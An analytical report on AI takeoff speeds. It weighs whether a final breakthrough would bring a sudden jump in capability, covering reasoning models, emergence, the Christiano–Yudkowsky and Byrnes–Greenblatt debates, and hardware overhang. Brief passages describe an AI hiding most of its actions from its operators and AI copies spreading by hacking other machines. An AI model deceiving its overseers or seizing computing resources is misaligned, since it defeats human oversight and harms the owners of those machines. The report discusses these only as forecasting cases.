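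The index puts o1-preview further ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 5.2 points. When it launched, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so that lead should have meant a horizon of nearly 40 minutes. A model can therefore be well ahead on one good measure and barely ahead on another.

The size of the jump also depends on which model is the baseline. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's own GPT-4o had a horizon of only nine minutes. Reasoning training may have been a large step for OpenAI, but part of that step was catching up with a competitor on this kind of work.

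### Can a metric create a jump?

An older dispute concerns how abilities change as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if only larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

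Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a completely correct answer counts, then:

score = *p*⁵

As the accuracy for each digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. The model improves steadily at single digits, but its score stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, much of the apparent jump disappeared.

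Their argument explains how a metric can exaggerate a jump, but the strict score is still valid for work that is useless unless it is entirely correct, such as a bank transfer, where one wrong digit is enough to ruin it. For that kind of work the jump in usefulness is real, and the partial-credit score would have given better warning of it.

The dispute is also about how abilities change with model size, rather than over time. An ability that appears suddenly as models grow will appear suddenly in time only if developers increase scale enough in a single step.

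Scores can also mislead when some models have had more practice than others at the type of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that apparent emergence gradually faded when they gave models this practice. Small models had seemed to lack some abilities partly because they had practised the relevant tasks so little. The same problem affects comparisons over time, because developers now train models for many of the tasks researchers use to measure progress.

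Benchmarks also differ in how quickly their scores rise with general capability. Epoch AI rates ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML as equally difficult, but a model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. If the index rises by 15.5 points a year, the ARC-AGI gain takes ten months and the WeirdML gain takes more than two years. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI might report a breakthrough during a period that looked uneventful on WeirdML.

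A benchmark can also hide a jump once models solve nearly all of it, because its scores no longer distinguish a small improvement from a very large one. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model to estimate how precisely a score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, would determine an AI model's place on the index. A score of 50% would determine it to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about four.

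Combining many benchmarks reduces these problems, but the result still depends on which benchmarks are chosen. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on all the tests for which Epoch AI had results for both. On about one in ten tests, the average improvement was essentially zero, while on most of the others it was more than five percentage points. Scores rose a great deal in mathematics but hardly at all in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken, although reasoning models did well on another test of open-ended answers. An index made mostly of writing tests would probably have shown no step in September 2024.

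### What can one case show about a last step?

Reasoning models are a useful precedent because the improvement was broad and took little extra training compute. They were the recent software idea most likely to cause a large jump, yet the largest estimate from the index is only about three years of progress.

One case is only weak evidence of how often such jumps happen, though. Suppose someone is unsure whether half of all major software ideas bring a jump of ten years or more, or only one in twenty. The chance that a given idea brings no such jump is 50% if half do and 95% if one in twenty does, so observing one case without a jump roughly doubles the odds in favor of one in twenty.

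Reasoning training improved skills that models already partly had. The GPT-4o versions of mid-2024 already scored about 49% on both GPQA Diamond and a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. The precedent therefore gives little indication of what would happen if the last breakthrough added something that models lacked almost entirely, such as long-term memory.

The case is better evidence about how long one project might stay ahead. According to Epoch AI, o1 led the index for a little over three months, the second-longest lead of any model since GPT-4's release but less than a third as long as GPT-4's. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3, above o1-preview but below the full o1. A last breakthrough that was as easy to reproduce would be unlikely to give its discoverer a long lead, though one that depended on unusual data or a secret technique might.

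It also shows how developers could lose preparation time without a jump. The index would take two years to rise 16.7 points at the trend before April 2024, but takes 13 months at the later trend. A developer who had planned two years of safety work before AI reached a particular level of capability would have had to finish in little more than half the time, even if no model had been far ahead of the one before.

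## Would weaker versions of the breakthrough come first?

Reasoning models first came out in a weaker form when OpenAI released o1-preview before the full o1. If the last breakthrough before human-level AI also has weak early versions that people use, capability may rise through those versions without a large jump. Christiano thinks valuable technologies usually develop this way. Yudkowsky and Byrnes doubt that AI will, for partly different reasons.

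### Christiano's argument

Christiano's main argument, from 2018, has three premises:

1. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a system than the system itself.
2. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, so somebody will build the slightly worse version as soon as it becomes possible.
3. An AI slightly worse than an extremely intelligent one would be almost as valuable. It would bring nearly as much economic growth and military strength.

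The slightly worse AI therefore comes first and transforms the world before the better one exists. By the same reasoning, it must have had a slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to the systems people use today. The argument has to hold at every step, because if one system is far more valuable than anything slightly easier to build, there is a jump at that point, even if progress is smooth everywhere else.

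Christiano turned the argument into a prediction about the economy. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later debate, he expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the recent rate of about 3%. He gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, which would skip that intermediate stage.

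In 2021 he gave two reasons for his view, either of which would make jumps less likely. The first is that an invention generally takes a great deal of work before it becomes valuable, so even a lone inventor would have to get through the poor versions. He considers this a strong regularity in the history of technology. The second, which he holds a little less firmly, is that larger rewards attract more people, so somebody else would probably have built the poor versions already.

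### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay claim by claim, and the two then debated it. Yudkowsky accepted that some weaker version nearly always comes first, but denied that it has to matter. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor started a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, but it produced hardly any power.

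Software also has thresholds of this kind. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program could predict the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky's most worrying example is an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. This AI would have good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. A slightly more capable AI that could hide everything might act very differently.

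He also objected to measuring a precursor by the share of the final ideas it contains. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the finished system's ability. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though, in his view, it added few new ideas to the AI technology of its day. Extra hardware also helped.

Some ideas also go unnoticed by almost everyone. Yudkowsky asked where to find the cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions, or the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. These examples are weaker than they look because customers tend to gather around one winner. People want the currency that others accept, so a slightly worse rival can end up with almost no users. This makes Bitcoin's lead in transactions a poor measure of how much better its design was.

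Christiano answered that the Wright brothers knew a few things others didn't, but that so few people were working on flight because the first planes were worth so little. Planes had to become much better before they mattered, and an industry grew as they improved. On this view, a small group can find a neglected secret in a tiny field, but not in one where thousands of people expect to get rich. Yudkowsky replied that hard inventions may need 20 or even 200 people, but that adding core researchers often stops helping beyond about 50. If so, more money would not guarantee that a series of useful weaker versions came first.

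The two also disagreed about how much weaker AI would affect the economy. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow institutions would keep it from having much effect on world output, however capable it was. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that nearly all the remaining delay comes from bureaucracy. If he is right, Christiano's prediction could fail without any jump in capability, because steadily better systems might barely show up in economic statistics.

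### Is human-level AI a new kind of thing?

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, and Rohin Shah debated the related question of how much we can learn from the history of other technologies. Shah started from roughly a 5% chance of an extreme jump, based on how rarely new technologies have had an enormous effect at once. He would change that estimate if he learned something specific about AI that set it apart, as dependence on new physics did for nuclear bombs.

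Bensinger thought Shah's starting point was wrong. He argued that once we know somebody is building a machine that can reason about any science, we should predict its effects from what such reasoning can do, and that the modest effects of the first steam engine and the first telescope are very weak evidence. He compared Shah's approach to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have a particular book because most shops don't sell books.

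Shah agreed that a completely new mechanism should change the estimate. But he saw no reason to think that a human brain is a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network, and he suspected that this was the real source of the disagreement. The record of gradual improvement applies to human-level AI if it is a larger and better version of present systems, but is much weaker evidence if it works on another principle.

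A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay suggested a way a new principle could cause a jump in software. Perhaps today's AI solves some necessary problem with an algorithm whose computation grows far too quickly as the problem gets larger. For example, sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting algorithm needs about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. With ten names, the difference hardly matters.

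Christiano asked for an example of such an improvement that had a significant economic effect, because he knew of none. He said that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff, and that his view would change a lot if they were common. The reader conceded that these jumps happen at most once or twice for any problem that many people care about, and are more common for problems that few people study. The transformer is a mild example of such an improvement, since Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, but that advantage built up over years.

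### Byrnes's brain in a box

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case for a large final step. Byrnes expects a small group to develop a new kind of AI that goes from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and perhaps within a single training run. He doesn't think large language models will ever reach that level, whatever developers add to them, but he states this as a premise and doesn't argue for it there.

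Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he believes it runs a single, more or less uniform learning algorithm. Nobody knows what that algorithm is, though neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could use it to simulate what the cortex does. He concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered, and that its core is fairly simple.

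One objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years and then arrive suddenly, but he names a few that arguably did, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and nuclear chain reactions. He also compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians have looked for a proof for generations, and there is a $1 million prize for finding one, yet it might still turn out to be short.

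The cost of computing also gives his argument some support. A reader of the post estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps about as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. Until recently, few researchers could have afforded many experiments of that size. Decades of failure to find a simple algorithm are weaker evidence against one if nobody could properly test the candidates.

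### How little work would remain?

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train and run a human-level AI of this kind. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. With GPT-4's training compute as the baseline, that is about 2 × 10²² operations. If the brain did that many operations over 30 years of learning, it would run at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range.

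He also thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models develop into superintelligence, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

Byrnes gives such a low number because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early, but he expects them to have trouble getting far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would start with nothing and have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. Reaching human understanding that way would be very hard, but Byrnes thinks that once an AI had done it, a little more training and research would take it well past the human level.

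Language models also raise the standard for any new kind of AI. A brain-like AI with the abilities of a toddler would be a great scientific achievement, but nobody would pay for it when a chatbot can write software. Weaker versions of the breakthrough might therefore exist and attract little attention.

But the closer language models are to HLMI when the new AI overtakes them, the smaller the jump to HLMI, even if the new AI goes on to far exceed human ability. Byrnes's scenario produces a large jump to HLMI only if language models stall well short of it, as he expects.

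His route doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He refers to a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), who wrote that:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. In *AI 2027*, improvement gets harder, but progress accelerates because AI systems supply far more effort. Byrnes expects effort to stay about the same and difficulty to fall sharply once somebody has the right idea. AI could then help with the research too, but he thinks that would only shorten an already short period.

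### What is the bottleneck?

Christiano could reply that an AI can run faster than a brain, have more artificial neurons and exist in many copies. Developers could use those advantages to make up for a poor algorithm, so useful systems should appear well before the algorithm is as good as the brain's.

Byrnes answers that smooth progress requires a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which would become much easier to interpret once people understood the main idea.

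In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that the algorithm's efficiency could be a bottleneck. The first working version might already beat people at various specific tasks but need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Closing that gap would take time, and meanwhile developers would run the inefficient version on their largest computers. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a much larger cluster would train a system able to automate big parts of AI research.

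By Byrnes's own figures, training the finished algorithm would need 2 × 10²² operations. A version a thousand times less efficient would need 2 × 10²⁵, about as many as GPT-4's training used, and Grok 4's training used 25 times as many as that. A developer with Grok 4's training compute could therefore train a version up to 25,000 times less efficient than the finished algorithm, provided that the early version keeps improving with scale. If it doesn't, no amount of hardware would make it useful, and Greenblatt's weak version would never appear.

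How long the inefficient stage lasts depends on how quickly researchers can tune the algorithm. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for language models, a thousandfold gain would take three years. At threefold a year, it would take more than six. Achieving the same gain within two years, Byrnes's upper limit, would require efficiency to improve about 32-fold a year. Byrnes denies that the rates for language models apply. In a note he added in July 2026, referring to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argued that any long series of improvements in those models comes from their dependence on data and compute, and that a brain-like AI wouldn't share this dependence.

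Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core is quick to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years of research to get from that core to today's systems. The brain looks much more complicated to him.

### The evidence from Go

Both men use Go as evidence. Greenblatt notes that programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability in Go and chess, and that programs using human games and rules of thumb got fairly close to the best players. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's strength by two to four standard deviations of human skill. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one means gaining about 5.5 standard deviations, which he estimates takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

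He expects slower gains in general ability around the point where AI matches the best humans, at about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same distance would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. On a software-limited path, however, much of that compute may already be available, so developers could cover part of the distance as quickly as they could organize larger training runs.

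Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. The older programs played respectably before a different method overtook them. Greenblatt thinks the comparison supports his side, because it would mean that language models automate a large share of human work first, and that the new method then passes the best humans over a year or two, on enormous computers. That would be very different from a small team surprising the world with a few chips.

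### Could developers combine the new idea with language models?

A new idea would cause a smaller jump in capability if developers could add an early version of it to an existing model. Even a crude form of brain-like learning might then be useful immediately, and each improvement would make the combined system somewhat better. Greenblatt expects this, and also expects that a brain-like AI would do better if developers trained it on more human text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

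Byrnes expects that building imitation into a brain-like learner would make it understand less. When a person hears a phrase that makes no sense to them, they ask what it means. A language model that meets the same phrase in training becomes more likely to repeat it. He accepts that people benefit from predicting what others will say, but regards that as a different skill from imitation. Greenblatt doesn't think the label matters, as long as human data helps the AI pass through the human range more gradually.

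Byrnes also doubts that the brain has other parts worth borrowing. The brain uses trial-and-error learning and feedback, for instance, but language model developers already know about these methods and use them where they help. He thinks the missing part is the algorithm of the cortex, and that it can't be added piece by piece.

Another commenter questioned this, arguing that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains, say, 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should work to some extent. It might be very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. The commenter admitted that one of the 20 could still account for most of the value.

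A third reader pointed out that copying is different from inventing. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked. But someone who copies a modern engine one piece at a time may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who try to reproduce the brain could be in that position. The final piece would then be a missing gear, even though there was no missing gear when the brain evolved.

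In response to these objections, Byrnes said he doesn't deny that weaker versions exist. He claims only that, until the work is nearly finished, a brain-like AI won't do anything impressive that language models can't. He thinks weaker versions may come first, but by no more than 30 person-years of research.

| | Byrnes | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the first system that matters | Perhaps one gaming chip, or a handful of data-centre chips | A very large cluster |
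| What delays superintelligence after the first impressive results | Almost nothing | Low compute efficiency, which takes time to improve |
| Effect of combining the new idea with language models | Little benefit, and possibly harm | Earlier usefulness and a smoother rise |
| What the new AI does before it becomes superintelligent | Very little that people notice | Big parts of AI research, more than a year earlier |

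### What the transformer's early years suggest

The transformer's early history fits Greenblatt's expectations better. The first transformer translated between languages better than the best earlier systems. Its inventors published the design, and many other groups adopted it. GPT-4 came out almost six years after the first transformer, following a lot of scaling and tuning.

*Foom & Doom 1* gives a similar history, with five years between the first large language models in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, but Byrnes draws a different lesson. Much of that time went into building huge data centres and training a large pool of experts, and he says the next kind of AI won't be delayed by either. So an idea that needed as much tuning as the transformer might still develop faster.

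The transformer also had weak competitors. GPT-2 impressed people in 2019 because no earlier program could write several coherent paragraphs. If a system built on another principle had already been as capable as GPT-4, GPT-2 would have seemed unimpressive. Most companies would probably have ignored transformers until one could beat the existing system.

But in that situation, perhaps nobody would have paid for a transformer that could. Investors financed a training run as large as GPT-4's because smaller models had already shown promise. An idea that is expensive to develop needs promising early versions to attract funding, and those versions will be visible, so only a cheap idea can stay obscure until it is almost finished. Byrnes's case for a sudden jump therefore depends heavily on his guess about compute, which is one of his least certain claims.

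Having more people working on the idea makes precursors more likely to appear, but it could also leave less time between them and the final system. Many new laboratories are looking for alternatives to today's language models, so the search for a successor isn't neglected in the way that flight was in 1900, and somebody is more likely to publish or sell an early version. But if only 30 person-years of work remained after the first promising result, 300 researchers who joined in might finish it within weeks.

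Outsiders could look for early evidence in the results of these new approaches. If one of them beat language models at some valuable task while still performing badly at most others, and then took years to improve, that would support Christiano and Greenblatt's view. If all of them stayed well behind language models, the evidence would be harder to interpret, because Byrnes's scenario would look the same as a dead end until shortly before the jump in capability.

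### Smooth progress can still be quick

Even if weaker versions come first, they may not come long before the breakthrough. One reader of Christiano's essay objected to the term "slow takeoff" because it suggests a world in which human-level robots have been walking around for decades. Christiano meant a process of only a few years, during which the world would change so fast that people could easily fail to prepare.

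In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a quantitative model of a smooth path to human-level AI. It measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software, so doubling software efficiency counts the same as doubling compute. Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In the model, crossing that gap takes about three years.

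Part of the speed comes from AI helping with AI research. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that early systems, such as OpenAI's programming model Codex, speed up the work slightly, while later ones do most of it. The last stages therefore pass much faster than the first.

More recent estimates of compute and software growth suggest that the gap could close about as quickly without any such acceleration. A simple calculation, separate from Davidson's model, gives the time needed to cover a 10,000-fold gap at a constant rate.

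| What improves | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 5-fold | 5.7 |
| Training compute, and software threefold a year | 15-fold | 3.4 |
| Training compute, and software tenfold a year | 50-fold | 2.4 |

The 10,000-fold figure is very uncertain because there is no agreed way to tell when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap could be ten times smaller or a thousand times larger. At 15-fold a year, crossing it would take about 2.6 years in the first case and 6 years in the second.

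Since 2023, others have departed from Davidson's three-year estimate in different ways. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the world changes radically within months, though no single idea is decisive. Byrnes rejects the basis of all such forecasts because he thinks the relation between compute and performance in today's models has no bearing on a different learning algorithm. A model like Davidson's can't be used to answer this objection, because it assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute. It does show that someone can reject the idea of a last great breakthrough and still expect AI to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in about three years.

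## How much would spare computing power enlarge the jump?

The effect of the last breakthrough depends partly on how many copies of the new system its owners can run. One human-level AI would be like one more worker, while 100,000 copies would match the workforce of a very large company. On a software-limited path, the owners may have spare computing power, called a hardware overhang, which they could use to run more copies almost at once.

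### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

"Singularity" in the title of Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 paper refers to an intelligence explosion, but most of the argument is about what hardware is available when human-level AI arrives. *Why early singularities are softer* gives the steps:

1. An AI's effective intelligence rises with the hardware it has. Its owners can use more hardware to run it faster, make it larger, or run more copies.
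2. If hardware is the limit, the makers of the first human-level AI will have little computing power left for a second copy, so further growth has to wait for more hardware.
3. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving during the wait, so there is plenty to spare when somebody finds the software.
4. Human-level AI that arrives early should therefore bring gradual change, at first only about as fast as hardware improves. If it arrives late, the change should be sharp.

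Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth. He also thought a late arrival would be dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared after years of disappointing results, and the leading project would be tempted to compromise on safety to stay ahead.

Salamon and Bostrom (2011) suggested in *The Intelligence Explosion* that people would keep buying computing power for new copies of the AI until another copy would earn less than its computing cost. Copies might also spread by hacking into other people's machines.

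Writers use "overhang" in several senses. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software arrives. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests asking instead whether developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Spare computing power lets a system's owners run more copies of it, and may also give them a more capable system if they can use it for training.

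### From one copy to 200,000

The effect of spare computing power depends heavily on how much computing power one copy of the AI needs. This report's own example starts with a cluster of 200,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| What one copy needs (FLOP/s) | Copies the cluster can run |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁰ (the whole cluster) | 1 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain) | 2,000 |
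| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure, or one chip) | 200,000 |

The real number would be smaller. Chips rarely work at full speed, the system has to fit into their memory, and the cluster already has other work to do. A better formula is:

copies = chips available ÷ chips needed for each copy

Each copy needs as many chips as its arithmetic or its memory requires, whichever is greater. The next table starts with one chip per copy and adds one illustrative adjustment at a time.

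| Adjustment | Chips per copy | Chips available | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips reach 30% of full speed | 3.3 | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| One copy fills the memory of eight chips | 8 | 200,000 | 25,000 |
| Other work keeps four-fifths of the chips | 8 | 40,000 | 5,000 |

Together the adjustments cut the number of copies by a factor of forty, but that still leaves 5,000. The memory adjustment may be too severe, because many copies can share one stored set of parameters and need extra memory only for their own work. The share of chips available could also rise quickly. If a chip rented for $2 an hour, a copy using eight chips would cost $16 an hour. Owners would move chips to the new system as long as a copy's work was worth more than that and more than the chips' previous use.

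The same cluster shows a weakness in the second step of Shulman and Sandberg's argument. At 30% of full speed, 200,000 chips perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. If a developer needs all of that to train the first human-level AI, the path is hardware-limited. But once training ends, the cluster can run 60,000 copies of that AI, assuming each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and memory isn't a problem.

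Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes that running the first human-level system takes up the largest computer. With today's methods, training takes that much computing power and running one copy takes far less, so the computer used for training could run many copies soon after the first. This could happen whether hardware or software was the limit, so an early arrival of human-level AI might not be as gradual as Sandberg expected.

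On a software-limited path, the hardware that accumulates before the last breakthrough enlarges the jump. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a two-year wait for the missing idea would multiply the number of possible copies of the AI by 11, and a five-year wait by about 380. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital may slow this growth.

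### How much are extra copies worth?

Sandberg treated effective intelligence as proportional to hardware. This conflicts with his reason for expecting a software bottleneck, which was that adding researchers does little to speed up discovery. If research is hard to divide among people, it may also be hard to divide among copies of an AI. The copies would do better at work that splits into separate jobs, such as preparing tax returns for a million households.

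Extra speed helps with work that has to happen in sequence. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* starts one scenario with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That multiplies out to the thinking of 900,000 people. Each AI can also do 30 years of uninterrupted thinking in one year, which no number of people can do. It would still have to wait for experiments, and running one AI on more chips eventually stops making it faster because the chips spend more time exchanging data.

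Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment on the effect of using more compute to run AI agents. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per 1% gain in speed.

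The agents' curve comes from a single run, and a human-level system might not get stuck in the same way. But if a system lacks an ability that the work requires, running it longer or running more copies may add little. Spare hardware could therefore help much less before the last breakthrough than after it.

### Would the copies only replace slightly worse software?

AI Impacts doubts that mass copying can cause a jump. Almost every product takes much less effort to reproduce than to develop, and software is especially easy to copy. If easy copying were enough to cause jumps, they would be common. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each already has a player that is only slightly worse. People have little reason to hurry, so they switch gradually.

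The same could happen with human-level AI. In the next table, another invented example, the work of one human-level copy counts as 1 and all 200,000 chips are in use before and after the breakthrough.

| Earlier system | Work done before | Work done after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good | 200,000 copies × 0.95 = 190,000 | 200,000 | 5% more |
| Much worse | 200,000 copies × 0.1 = 20,000 | 200,000 | 10-fold |
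| Just as good, but needs 100 chips per copy | 2,000 copies × 1 = 2,000 | 200,000 | 100-fold |

Spare hardware can enlarge a jump in capability but doesn't cause one. If the earlier system is nearly as good as the new one, the breakthrough changes very little, even with 200,000 copies. If the earlier system does only a tenth as much work, the breakthrough raises total work tenfold, whether there is one copy or 200,000. The extra copies make that gain matter to the rest of the world, because it equals 180,000 workers instead of less than one.

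The case in the last row is harder for AI Impacts. The amount of AI labour rises a hundredfold because the new software needs much less computing power to run, but no copy is more capable than before. AI Impacts could rightly reply that this fall in the computing power needed is itself a jump, but a forecaster who tracked only the capability of the best system would miss it.

AI Impacts also accepted in 2018 that human-level software, if developed then, would be so much better than what computers were already doing that it might spread fast and cause a discontinuity. But the software would already be a discontinuity by other measures.

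If software is the limit and many small breakthroughs remain, human-level AI could arrive decades after the hardware for it existed and still bring only a small change. Developers would fill their computers with each new system, and each would be slightly better than the one it replaced. Sandberg's claim that a late arrival can hardly be smooth therefore holds only if nothing close to human-level AI is using the hardware in the meantime.

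In 2010, a human-level system would have had no close predecessor. AI companies' chips now run language models, so the size of a jump depends on how much better the new system is than those models. If language models stall well below human level and somebody then finds the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, which needs little computing power, the data centres that companies built for language models would become the overhang for the new system.

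### When a better algorithm has to wait for compute

Spare hardware can be used to train the new system as well as run it. This can affect how good the system is, because some algorithms, such as the transformer, are much more useful when trained with more compute.

Economists usually write AI capability, *C*, as the product of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training compute, *T*. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme model in which algorithms help only up to the point that compute allows:

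usual model: *C* = *A* × *T*

capped model: *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. In the capped model, if compute stays fixed while algorithms improve, capability stops rising at *T*². With some invented numbers, the order in which software and hardware arrive matters a great deal.

| Situation | *A* | *T* | *C*, usual model | *C*, capped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
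| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Better algorithm only | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| More compute only | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Both | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |

In the usual model, the better algorithm raises capability a hundredfold whenever it arrives. In the capped model, it produces that increase at once only if the compute is already there. If the algorithm arrives first, it has no immediate effect, and capability then rises only as fast as developers build larger computers.

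The jump is smaller when spare compute is limited. At *T* = 1,000, the new algorithm would raise capability tenfold, from 100,000 to 1 million. In this model, the spare compute and the improvement in the algorithm therefore each set an upper limit on the jump.

Real algorithms probably fall somewhere between the two models. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected larger computers. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that nobody could afford to use, and couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, they might turn to methods that use small training runs better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The cap would then be less strict than the record suggests.

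Forethought argues that an algorithm whose benefit grows with scale would produce a bigger jump if it were discovered later. In its example, an algorithm worth a threefold gain in compute today might be worth a hundredfold gain if researchers first found it years later, when training runs were larger.

The transformer gives some idea of how much spare computing power would enlarge the jump. If nobody had found it until 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply a jump of 352-fold instead of 77-fold, or about 4.6 times as large. Measured in years of compute growth, though, the six-year delay would have added only about one year to the jump, raising it from about 3.1 years to 4.2. This calculation relies on extrapolated curves and assumes that researchers would have found no other replacement for the LSTM during those years.

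A long delay in discovering such an algorithm may also be unlikely. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at 2026 levels of compute, perhaps by 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. As compute grows, researchers need less skill to notice that the idea works. So the same growth in compute that would enlarge the jump also makes early discovery more likely. This is less reassuring if the idea works only when several unfamiliar parts are combined, since researchers might never try them together.

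The same reasoning applies to proposals to slow AI down. *AI 2040*, a plan that Forethought discusses, would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. If the slowdown worked, it would create the kind of overhang that Shulman and Sandberg warned about. Forethought doubts the slowdown would work, because each increase in compute would make the missing algorithms easier to find.

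Limiting training compute would avoid both problems. Forethought thinks such limits would be more effective than earlier estimates implied, because better algorithms yield larger gains when training uses more compute. Between 2017 and 2025, better algorithms produced about a 21,400-fold gain at the compute developers used, but would have produced only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. In 2010, Sandberg also mentioned deliberately slowing hardware progress, but wondered who would want to do it.

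### Old and new chess programs

Chess programmers can measure a past overhang directly, because a new program can run at the speed of an old computer. In 2021 Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a careful experiment, after a discussion with Shulman. His post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two matches:

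- **On the old computer:** reduce the new program's computing power until it only just beats the old program. The reduction shows how much the software has improved at the scale its earlier programmers had in mind.
- **On the new computer:** increase the old program's computing power until it can compete with the new one. The increase includes both the general improvement and the adaptation to bigger computers.

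If the old program needs 10,000 times as much computing power to match the new one, but a 100-fold cut is enough to bring the new program down to the old one's level, much of the new program's advantage depends on having a big computer.

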